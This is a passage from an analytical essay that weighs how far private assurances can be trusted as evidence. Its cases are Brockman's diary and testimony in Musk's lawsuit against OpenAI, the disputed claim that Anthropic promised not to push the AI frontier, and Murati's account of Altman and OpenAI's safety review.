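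*What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman privately asked himself that question just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. The question is fair evidence of a motive and should make a reader somewhat more doubtful that his September assurance was sincere, but it doesn't show how he worded the assurance. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He could have told Musk that OpenAI would remain one and still believe his testimony, if he thought he was only describing the plan.

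Brockman's private journal passes most of a historian's tests, since he wrote it at the time, from direct knowledge, and with no reader in mind, and several lines are very damaging to him. But people also use journals to try out thoughts they don't keep. SOURCE // NEWS's *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* reported his explanation that the entries were not a straightforward log of what he did or felt. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the text partly supports him. On a single day, he wrote that Sutskever had said he could be happy in a nonprofit, concluded that both of them "truly want the b-corp", and wrote that they would prefer the nonprofit to joining Tesla, Musk's car company.

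### Quotations that lost their conditions

Even with the text in front of them, lawyers and reporters often passed on versions that were stronger or simpler than what Brockman had typed, so memory was not the only thing that changed these words.

| Version that circulated | Brockman's notes | What went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" (his court filing) | "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something" | Musk was proposing a for-profit form |
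| Brockman called his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie" (a news report) | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | The "if", and his decision not to say it |
| The founders' "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" (the filing) | The same words, then "it's not super clear how we get there" | Their uncertainty |

The Next Web report in the table presents a man's reason for not making a statement as an admission that he had made it falsely. Gonzalez Rogers's summary was closer to the notes, but she too left out the condition about three months later, writing that the representation "would be 'a lie'". She was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge reads the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that wants a trial. She concluded that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. Musk's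 lawyer, Marc Toberoff, made a much stronger claim when he told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances.

OpenAI's selection needs the same care. In its post, OpenAI restored context that helped the company, but its commentary passes over the line in which Brockman expected Musk to be right to call him dishonest. OpenAI explains that Brockman and Sutskever feared it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and convert later. That accounts well for the line about a lie, but less well for the one about honesty.

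### The question about Musk's children

Altman's most quoted testimony was about a 2017 conversation over control of the proposed company. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman says his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Altman recalled that Musk "said something like" he hadn't thought about it a ton, but maybe he should pass it to his children.

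Retellings of Altman's account usually leave out the question that prompted the remark, the "maybe", and his own doubt about the exact words. Altman describes Musk thinking aloud in answer to an awkward question. OpenAI had written four months earlier that Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI", which sounds much more like a plan. Both versions come from OpenAI's side, so they don't corroborate each other. The September call notes that OpenAI published don't mention the exchange. If Brockman wrote it down on another day, that note would be stronger evidence than both accounts.

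The remark was odd enough to be memorable, and Musk's known demand for control makes it plausible. It is weak evidence of what he intended to do with AGI, but better evidence of why the others refused him, because their refusal depended on how the remark struck them. Even so, after nine years of hostility, Altman may remember the moment as more hair-raising than it was at the time.

In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors to choose between Musk, "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", and Altman, whom she said all the documents supported. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) also quoted Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, arguing that the defendants could not win if jurors didn't trust Altman. Molo had questioned Altman at length about colleagues who called him deceptive. Both lawyers overstated their case. Zilis's emails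 and some of Brockman's lines support parts of Musk's story, and the people who backed Altman included colleagues with fortunes at stake. But the September call notes would count against Musk even if jurors believed nothing Altman said.

### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

Musk often explains why he helped found OpenAI by telling a story about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and once his close friend. They argued about whether advanced AI might replace humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Several versions of the story have been published, and they differ.

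The physicist Max Tegmark heard Musk and Larry Page argue at a party in California's Napa Valley, and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page thinks that digital life is a natural next step in evolution, and worries that fear of AI will delay it or put AI into military hands. Page accuses Musk of speciesism "at times" during a long evening of cocktails. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and makes the accusation its climax, with Musk replying that he is indeed pro-human. The New York Times, also in 2023, placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday celebrations in 2015 and reported that Musk called the insult the last straw.

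The date changes the meaning of the story. If the insult came in the summer of 2015, it was a few months before OpenAI's founding and could well have prompted it, whereas in 2013 Google had not yet bought the AI lab DeepMind. Tegmark's presence favours 2015, since he seems to have got to know Musk only in 2014. The friends may also have had the same argument more than once, and Musk could have combined several evenings in his memory, as Dean did with his meetings.

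Musk's first legal complaint against OpenAI, from February 2024, gives the 2013 date and follows Isaacson's version almost word for word, including the retort. The biography and the complaint therefore count as one source. Musk presumably told the story to Isaacson, Isaacson polished it, and Musk's lawyers used the polished version in the complaint. Page doesn't appear to have given his own account in public.

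Research on retelling explains this kind of drift quite well. *Retelling Is Not the Same as Recalling* attributes part of it to selective rehearsal, in which each telling exercises the parts of a memory that the speaker includes and the rest fades. The psychologists Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh had students read about a roommate and then write a letter either complaining about the roommate or recommending them. The students later remembered more of the details that suited their letter, and misremembered others in the same direction. Musk has told his story for years to explain why he was right to worry about Google. Page's fear of military control doesn't serve that purpose, and by 2023 Musk's account no longer included it.

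Still, Page probably used the word. Musk and Tegmark both heard it, and Tegmark published it well before the lawsuit, although he was hardly neutral, since Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark helped to found. It is much less clear whether Page meant it as an insult, a philosophical point or a joke between friends, and a remark at a party is very weak evidence of what Google intended to do.

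### Why a jury may hear all this

Most of the private statements in Musk's case fall outside the American ban on hearsay. A promise from Altman would be a verbal act, so the jury would need to know only whether he made it. Even when the truth of a statement matters, under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence a party's own words are not hearsay if the opponent offers them against that party. Musk could therefore use Brockman's journal against Brockman, and OpenAI could use Musk's remark about his children against Musk. The rule also covers statements that a party's employees and agents make about their work while they hold the job.

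Brockman could not simply offer his own journal as proof that he had been honest, because he would be quoting himself. Other Federal Rules of Evidence may still let his lawyers use parts of it. Rule 803(3) admits a statement of what the writer intended or felt at that moment, but not one that looks back to prove what had happened. On that basis, "we truly want the b-corp" can show what Brockman wanted on 6 November 2017. Rule 106 addresses OpenAI's complaint about cherry-picking by letting a party who objects to a selective quotation introduce the rest of the passage if fairness requires it.

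Messages through Zilis have two layers, what Brockman told her and what she told Musk, and a lawyer has to justify using each as evidence. Page's remark is simpler because Musk can repeat it to explain his own state of mind, without anyone having to establish what Page believed. Jurors may easily forget that the remark, used this way, isn't evidence of Page's beliefs.

Judges admit an opponent's statements without requiring any guarantee that they are trustworthy. The committee that drafted the rules reasoned that people can hardly complain of having no chance to cross-examine themselves, and that they can take the stand to explain. The fact that a jury heard a remark therefore doesn't make it more likely to be accurate. Readers benefit afterwards, when the other side produces the rest of the page the remark came from.

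### What the court decided

On the eve of trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which bore most directly on whether Altman and Brockman had knowingly deceived him. According to Fortune (2026), that left only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment from the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. The jurors did not decide the underlying dispute, and the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026).

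Those questions depended on dates. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off for the first count as 5 August 2021, three years to the day before Musk filed in federal court, with later dates for the other two. OpenAI argued that any harm he complained of happened before the cut-offs. It had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and when Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new entity. Musk also told the jury that he began losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks, which probably weakened his case.

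OpenAI's later conduct doesn't show whether anyone made Musk a promise. In October 2025 it finished restructuring into a public benefit corporation in which its nonprofit holds a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit controls the company and that Musk accepted this structure in 2017, while Musk accuses OpenAI of stealing a charity.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing the appeal. It looks difficult, since the judge said that the timing was a question of fact and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*),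 and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought such appeals were rarely possible.

*Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July Musk won an order that could get his separate antitrust claims heard. A court could decide those claims, which concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, without considering what anyone told Musk in 2017.

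## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

No court case seems to have produced a record of what Amodei told Moskovitz, so the argument over it rests mainly on forum posts. The argument began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three language models, and announced that the largest, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Several people on an online forum where many AI safety researchers write objected that Anthropic had let them believe it would not push the frontier. Moskovitz wrote publicly around the same time that he had believed this too.

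### Who reported what

Moskovitz's post has since disappeared and survives only in other people's quotations. According to these, he understood that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Nobody seems to have published the date of his conversation with Amodei. The date matters, as in Musk's case, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, and an assurance he heard later can't have persuaded him to invest.

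Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known for essays on AI, then described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 about Anthropic's plans for scaling (training ever larger models). Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier and do safety research on them, but would release only "second-best" ones to the public. It would wait for another lab to release something stronger before catching up. That way it would avoid speeding up a race while staying relevant.

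The two accounts have already been confused. A 2025 comment is introduced as a recap of the Moskovitz quotation but reproduces Gwern's words, which begin by mentioning "Dustin" in the third person. Perhaps the copies are missing an image of Moskovitz's post. A reader who trusts the introduction would think Moskovitz had described an October 2022 conversation and a detailed release policy, neither of which appears in the words other people quote from him.

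Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, wrote in a 2025 essay that a third listener, Nishad Singh, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in Anthropic. Samin kept most of his sources for new information secret, so this account is second-hand at best.

One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2023, gave a different account during the argument over Claude 3. They wrote that the strategy had been "more amorphous" than a rule against advancing the state of the art, and that Anthropic had wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. The employee had talked regularly to senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them describe a commitment. They had heard the rumour once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider,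 and thought it was an honest miscommunication that had become exaggerated as people repeated it.

A critic answered that another Anthropic employee had called the idea widespread in 2022, before this one joined, and privately sent the exact words. The newer employee replied that the critic had described them wrongly, because they referred only to general thoughts about strategy. Both had read the same text but disagreed about whether it described a commitment.

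Other employees said at a social event that holding back had been a de facto priority for a while but "never an explicit commitment". The person who published this remark did so about a year after hearing it and introduced it with "something like", so the best-known denial is also someone's memory of a private conversation. In 2024 another commenter reported asking Anthropic directly whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The commenter said Anthropic answered no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release.

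| Who | What they reported | When they reported it | How the account reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | A commitment not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch | March 2024 | First-hand, through other people's quotations |
| Gwern | A policy of training strong models and releasing second-best ones | March 2024, 17 months after the talk | First-hand, after reading Moskovitz |
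| Singh | The same impression as Moskovitz | 2025 | Through Samin and an undisclosed source |
| Employee who joined in 2023 | An "amorphous" strategy and no commitment | March 2024 | First-hand, about senior staff in general |
| Employees at a social event | A priority, never an explicit commitment | 2025, about a year after the event | A critic's memory of the conversation |
| Anthropic | No such policy | 2024 | A commenter's report of its answer |

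### What Anthropic would have had to do

Both first-hand accounts describe something narrower than a promise not to push the frontier, which is how people usually summarize the dispute. Moskovitz's version concerns launches and is qualified by the word "meaningfully". Gwern's expressly allows Anthropic to train models beyond the frontier. Anthropic could have kept to either version while having the best model in the world, as long as it wasn't the first to release one that good.

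It is harder to say whether the release of Claude 3 broke the supposed commitment. Anthropic claimed in its announcement that Opus beat its peers on most common benchmarks, but acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had since reported higher scores for a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4. One reader who collected the numbers found that this version beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had a score. The newer GPT-4 also scored higher on another tester's set of 267 word puzzles, 31.0 to 27.3. But one of the people who had first doubted that Claude 3 was an advance changed their mind after a day of using it, because it seemed noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning.

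If Anthropic's reported answer is accurate, the company thought it had moved the frontier, though people could still dispute whether it did so "meaningfully". A defender could call Opus a small step that set off no race, since OpenAI had released the first GPT-4 a year earlier and was plainly working on a successor. A critic could reply that Anthropic advertised Opus as the most intelligent model on the market, and that a lab can't claim a lead in its marketing and then deny it when reminded of a pledge. I think the critic has the stronger argument about the marketing, but it doesn't settle what Amodei said.

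### What Anthropic said and did at the time

Amodei's public statements before Claude 3 resemble Gwern's account but are weaker as commitments. On a podcast in 2022 he said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building models much bigger than other labs' or stirring up excitement about them, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He was giving his opinion about what the company should do, though a hopeful listener could take it as a resolution to stay slightly behind. Claude 3, released a year after GPT-4, arguably fits that opinion.

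Anthropic's conduct in 2022 is better evidence. In March 2023, five months after Amodei's talk with Gwern, Anthropic explained publicly that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had begun to offer Claude to users now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. So Anthropic did have a strong unreleased model when Amodei talked to Gwern, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

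Amodei told the same story himself in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic held the model back because it might "kick off an arms race", and felt free to release it after "someone else did". He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive" and thought it had probably gained the world a few months.

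This account flatters Amodei, and he gave it more than three years after the event, so on its own it would deserve some suspicion. But it matches what Anthropic wrote in 2023, and Gwern described the same sequence of holding back, waiting for a rival and then releasing. So Amodei very likely told Gwern something of the kind. According to Tech Newsday, Amodei described the episode as a "one-time overhang", which sounds like a single decision about one model. If he told people in 2022 that Anthropic was holding Claude back until another lab moved, some of them could easily have mistaken a description of current practice for a standing policy.

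Gwern also pointed out that Claude 1 and Claude 2 had always seemed to match the policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because a lab trying its hardest and failing to catch OpenAI would have released the same two models. Withholding a finished product is better evidence, because a lab that only wanted to win would have had a strong reason to release it.

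### What Anthropic told investors

Critics contrast these assurances with a leaked 2023 investor pitch, in which Anthropic wrote that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One critic argued that if Amodei told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, he must have been lying to somebody.

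Gwern, whose account the critics were using, disagreed, arguing that Anthropic could train a model good enough to discourage newcomers and still not release its best work first. Two leading labs might settle into a stable market in which nobody else would spend $10 billion on a rival model, because the leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they had held back. Others suggested that "anyone" meant newer companies, not OpenAI, though this seems a strained reading of a request for a very large sum of money.

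It is also hard to believe that investors would put billions into a company that had promised to sell inferior products. In reply, one commenter described a startup, evidently OpenAI, that had raised tens of billions of dollars while warning investors to treat their money as something like a donation. Anthropic's first backers were unusual as well. Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in the first round, wrote in 2025 that he thought the founders hadn't wanted venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part in their early strategy.

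The pitch and the private assurances have the same weakness as evidence of what Amodei intended, because each audience probably wanted to hear what it was told. An investor who remembered Amodei saying that Anthropic would hold back its best products and might earn less as a result would be a much more useful witness than Moskovitz or Gwern.

### What two similar accounts add up to

Moskovitz and Gwern apparently talked to Amodei separately, but their accounts are not independent. Gwern had read Moskovitz's first, and wrote of sharing "the same impression everyone else seems to have". By then the idea that Anthropic had promised to stay behind the leaders had been going around for some time. One blogger who follows AI closely remembered hearing it many times but couldn't find a source. Gwern could also have read Anthropic's March 2023 explanation and later remembered parts of it as things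 Amodei had said.

On the other hand, Gwern supplied details missing from Moskovitz's surviving words, such as the plan to train models beyond the frontier for research. Someone only echoing Moskovitz would not have needed them. Some of those details also make Anthropic look less restrained, which would be unexpected from someone embellishing a story about a broken promise.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much more the accounts support one claim than another. Suppose that if Amodei had conveyed that Anthropic meant to hold back its releases, each listener would have a 60% chance of reporting this, and if he hadn't, a 10% chance. A reader who began 50% confident that he had conveyed it should be 86% confident after hearing Moskovitz's account alone. An independent second account would raise this to 97%. If there is an even chance that Gwern would have agreed with Moskovitz whatever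 Amodei said, his account would raise it only to 90%.

The accounts are much weaker evidence about whether Amodei also promised to keep to the plan. Moskovitz used the word "commitment", which he might do with probability 0.6 if Amodei had made a promise and 0.3 if Amodei had only described a plan, since people readily turn a welcome plan into a pledge. Gwern wrote of a "policy" and an "impression", words that are slightly more likely if there was no promise (say 0.5) than if there was one (0.4). Together the two accounts give a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favor of a promise. A reader who thought it 30% likely that such a plan would come with a promise should raise that to only 41%. Samin acknowledged that it was unclear whether Gwern had heard a commitment.

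Amodei may also have used the same ambiguous phrase with both listeners. Executives often repeat themselves, and a sentence such as "we don't want to meaningfully advance the frontier" can express a wish or a rule. The employee's report of hearing no commitment is some evidence that Amodei was expressing a wish, but this employee had an interest in protecting the company's reputation and may never have discussed the subject with him in 2022.

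### Six explanations

The commenter who mislabelled Gwern's words in 2025 also listed six possible explanations for the listeners' beliefs. The table adds the evidence that would favour each one.

| Explanation | What would favour it | What there is so far |
|---|---|---|
| The listeners read too much into Amodei's words | Notes in which he only describes current practice | Anthropic was holding back a model in October 2022, so he had such a practice to describe |
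| He expressed himself badly | Confusion in several directions, and a prompt correction once he learned of it | Listeners did come away with different impressions, but he seems not to have corrected them publicly |
| He changed his mind | Records of one plan before ChatGPT and another after it | His remarks of 2023 and 2026 fit this well |
| He was vague on purpose, to reassure an important backer | Messages in which he or a colleague chose the wording for its effect | "Meaningfully" would serve this purpose, but honest people hedge too |
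| He lied | A plan from 2022 to release the strongest possible model as soon as possible | Nothing this direct; the pitch to investors concerns training |
| He deceived himself | Notes from the time that contradict what he now sincerely remembers | Nothing public |

The best-supported explanation is a change of mind. On a podcast in 2023, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, and that it had done a lot to stay on the frontier once the "ecosystem had changed". One commenter gave the same history, in which Anthropic intended not to push the frontier, held to that until about mid-2022, and gave it up after ChatGPT. That would put the change very close to Gwern's conversation, so Amodei may have been describing a plan he would drop within months.

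The list treats a change of mind as close to a broken commitment, and later denials as close to lies. This follows only if Amodei had made a commitment. If he had described a plan, he was free to change it, and the employees who deny that there was ever a commitment are telling the truth. The explanation that he changed his mind fits both cases, and the surviving accounts don't show which one happened.

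Amodei would have said the same words whether he expressed himself badly or was deliberately vague, so no quotation from the conversation could show which it was. Lawyers could examine Brockman's motives because he wrote down what he planned to tell Musk and why. A similar note by Amodei would help. Without one, the best evidence is what he did after learning of the confusion. Someone who misled a funder by accident usually wants to correct the misunderstanding, while someone who benefited from it might prefer to leave it alone. Amodei's apparent silence since March 2024 is therefore evidence of deliberate vagueness, but only slight evidence, because a company's lawyers and press officers also advise silence about most rumours.

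An outright lie is the least likely of the six explanations. In October 2022 Anthropic was giving up money and fame to do what Gwern says Amodei described. Amodei could have been lying about the future, but that would be very hard to prove because Anthropic's conduct at the time made him believable. Self-deception is harder to rule out. Someone who makes a series of small exceptions may sincerely remember having always intended to allow them.

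The list's author argued that readers needn't choose among the more damaging explanations, since the practical question is how far to trust what Amodei says. That goes too far, because each explanation calls for a different kind of caution. If Amodei changed his mind, his statements about present plans are reliable but may soon be out of date. If he was deliberately vague, a reader should ignore his general reassurances and rely on specific ones. If he lied, even the specific ones are weak evidence.

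### Samin's case and the replies

Samin used the Moskovitz story to open a much longer argument that Anthropic is untrustworthy. In his account, Amodei and his colleagues gave investors and prospective employees the impression of a promise, let it help them recruit and raise money, and then began routinely releasing frontier models without admitting to any change. He urged Anthropic's staff to demand an explanation.

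He supported this with other episodes. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing the ban. After this became public in 2024, a co-founder said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, and a former employee replied that his had been entirely explicit. Samin also accused Anthropic of working to weaken a Californian AI safety bill while its staff believed it cautiously supported the bill, and of quietly loosening its written safety policy. Documents such as the severance agreements are better evidence of the company's candour than anyone's memory of 2022, but they bear only indirectly on what Amodei told Moskovitz.

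Samin's most interesting argument is about the direction in which Anthropic's leaders changed their minds. He reasoned that if they were honestly learning, their changes of mind should go both ways, but in his view they have consistently moved towards a less cautious company. If there were five changes and each was equally likely to go either way, all five would go towards less caution one time in 32. If the leaders cared mainly about keeping up with rivals, and each change had a 90% chance of going towards less caution, all five would do so 59% of the time. That is about 19 times as likely, so five such changes would be strong evidence for the second explanation.

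However, the five changes would have to be independent, as witnesses must be. ChatGPT set off a commercial race that gave Anthropic the same new reason to move faster on each question, and an honest leader might have responded the same way five times. If all five changes had one cause, they count as one change, and the ratio falls to 1.8. Samin also chose the examples, although he conceded that other AI companies had behaved worse over the California bill.

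The most recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in early 2026, as Samin would have predicted. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a few months of very fast progress had convinced him that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. A leading lab gives up little by calling for the whole industry to slow down, and might even protect its lead. Delaying its own training is a greater sacrifice, so it is stronger evidence against the view that Anthropic only ever moves towards racing.

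Amodei also described Anthropic's strategy since its founding as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it too fast. The aim was to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, which would push labs to compete on safety. This is his 2026 account of the founding. The strategy is compatible with holding back the first Claude, but a company that sold only second-best models would find it hard to stay commercially successful for long.

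An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 answered similar criticism elsewhere, writing that many of the factual claims in another critical essay from 2025 were wrong. The employee had written down personal conditions for quitting, including a severe or wilful violation of the safety policy, and said they would have left and spoken out years ago if they shared the essay's view. This account carries some weight because the employee knows things that outsiders don't and set the conditions in advance. But the conditions are useful only if it is clear what would meet them, and a critic complained that they couldn't see what would.

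An OpenAI employee rejected the charge that both labs were untrustworthy, arguing that leaders naturally revise their views in a field where everyone keeps learning. The employee's example was that OpenAI had once expected never to have more than 200 staff. The example is weak because nobody gave OpenAI money on the understanding that it would stay small. Samin mainly objects that Anthropic did not tell the people who had relied on its earlier view that it had changed its mind.

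### How serious a false impression is

Some commenters mostly blamed the people who had believed Anthropic would hold back. One wrote that hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could refrain from advancing its own field for long, and that people who had expected Anthropic to do so should ask what else they believed because they wanted it to be true. Another, who had also expected Anthropic to break the commitment, replied that the commitment had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT, when nobody knew how much money was at stake. The first commenter's argument is useful for predicting a lab's behaviour, but it has less bearing on what Amodei said, because people often make promises they are unlikely to keep.

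Others thought that even an accidental false impression was serious. The person who listed the six explanations would forgive most people for expressing themselves badly, but not someone raising huge sums to build a technology that could be very dangerous. Another objection was that Anthropic shouldn't gain funding and staff from an ambiguity and then escape any obligation because of it. A company can't correct every rumour about itself, but this one concerned a main reason some people gave for supporting Anthropic.

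The objection is weak for 2022, when Anthropic's leaders may not have known what their listeners had concluded. It is much stronger for the period after March 2024, because Anthropic employees took part in the public argument and knew what Moskovitz and Gwern believed. Anthropic could have ended most of the confusion with a short public statement that it had once planned to hold back releases, had never meant this as a promise, and had changed its plan after ChatGPT. The commenter who asked the company directly got part of that answer, but it was a private reply relayed on a forum, so everyone else had to rely on another remembered exchange.

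Moskovitz has not pressed the point in public. In Stratechery's October 2025 *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he did not mention a broken promise, though the interviewer did not ask about one. He said he was an observer on Anthropic's board and did not feel "super resolved" about the tension between funding safety and helping to create dangerous capabilities. He also said that the world might have developed AI differently, but "now we're in this one".

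His post in 2024 embarrassed a company in which he had invested, so he probably believed what he wrote. Since then he has had money, access and some influence to lose by repeating it. He has stayed on as an observer, which is slight evidence that he doesn't see the episode as a betrayal, but he might also have stayed because he thought leaving would make Anthropic less careful.

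## What Sam Altman told OpenAI's executives and board

In 2023 Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, asked a colleague to check something Altman had told her, and the colleague gave a different account. The episode became one of the board's reasons for dismissing Altman. Nobody who heard Amodei's plans in 2022 seems to have asked one of his colleagues at the time whether they had understood him correctly.

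OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted the board's statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Four directors had signed the decision: Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman from the board. More than 750 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

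The board gave no examples of what it meant. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not get into why. The examples came out later, in a 2024 podcast interview with Toner, in sworn depositions in 2025, and at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026.

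### The conversation about the safety board

OpenAI has a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through it. She then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was "misalignment" between the two men and that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

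A lawyer asked Murati whether, "as you understand it", Altman's statement to her had been true. She answered "No."

News reports of Altman's testimony six days later contain no specific reply about this conversation. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so". He also said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. Altman would be almost equally likely to give a general denial like this if he had lied to Murati, misunderstood Kwon or forgotten the conversation, so it barely helps a reader choose between these explanations.

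Each of the three people could know only part of what happened.

| Person | Knew at first hand | Had to learn from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | What Kwon had told him, if anything; what he told Murati; what he believed | What Kwon told Murati |
| Kwon | What the lawyers had decided; what he told Altman and Murati | What Altman told Murati |
| Murati | What Altman told her; what Kwon told her | What Kwon had told Altman; what Altman believed |

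Murati's "No" is therefore good evidence that Altman's statement was false, but much weaker evidence that he knew it was false. The lawyer allowed for this by including "as you understand it" in the question. Reporters were less careful. Peters wrote that she had testified that Altman "lied to her", but the word "lied" does not appear in the exchange he quotes. Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, turns the claim that the model did not need a review into a claim that lawyers had cleared it to "bypass" one. Even recorded testimony can be attached to the wrong person, as when Bloomberg reported Murati recalling that Musk was "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) makes clear that she was talking about Altman.

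Altman could have misinformed Murati without lying. Kwon might have told him that no law required a review, and Altman might have thought this settled what OpenAI's own procedures required. Or Altman might have told Murati what he expected the lawyers to decide, and she might have heard it as their decision. The reported testimony doesn't specifically support either possibility, but busy people often garble legal advice.

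An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a reader should infer from the discrepancy. Suppose an honest but hurried executive accidentally misreports 5% of the opinions he passes on from colleagues. An unscrupulous one accidentally misreports just as many and knowingly misstates another 10%. A reader who thought Altman equally likely to be either, and then learned that he had misreported Kwon's opinion, should be 75% sure that he was unscrupulous. But a third of the unscrupulous executive's wrong statements are honest mistakes, so the chance that Altman lied about Kwon's opinion would be only 50%.

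The statement was easy to check, which also counts slightly in Altman's favour. Murati only had to ask Kwon, and a careful liar would avoid claims that a colleague could easily contradict. This matters less if Altman expected her to take his word for it.

### What Murati gained by checking

Murati asked Kwon while the model was still awaiting release, when everyone could still remember what they had said. If she had waited until the lawsuit, Kwon might have been able to say only what he would normally have advised. She could also ask him a narrow question he was well placed to answer, namely what the legal department had decided. Moskovitz could rely only on his memory of what Amodei told him and on what Anthropic did later.

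Murati also didn't have to work out whether Altman was lying, because sending the model to review was sensible whether he had lied, misunderstood Kwon or expressed himself badly. Suppose a needless review would do one unit of harm through delay, and wrongly skipping a review would do twenty. The review is then the better choice whenever there is more than about a 5% chance that the model needs one. After talking to Kwon, Murati had good reason to think the chance was far higher. Someone who has to act on a private assurance can often decide this way, without first working out the speaker's motives.

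Checking with Kwon did less to explain the error. To learn more about its cause, Murati would have needed to take Kwon's answer back to Altman and ask where his own version came from. It is unclear from the reports of her testimony whether she did. A written reply from that week would be the best evidence of what Altman had believed. Kwon's account also reached the public mainly through Murati.

### How the story reached the board

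*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner testified that Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent all three a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

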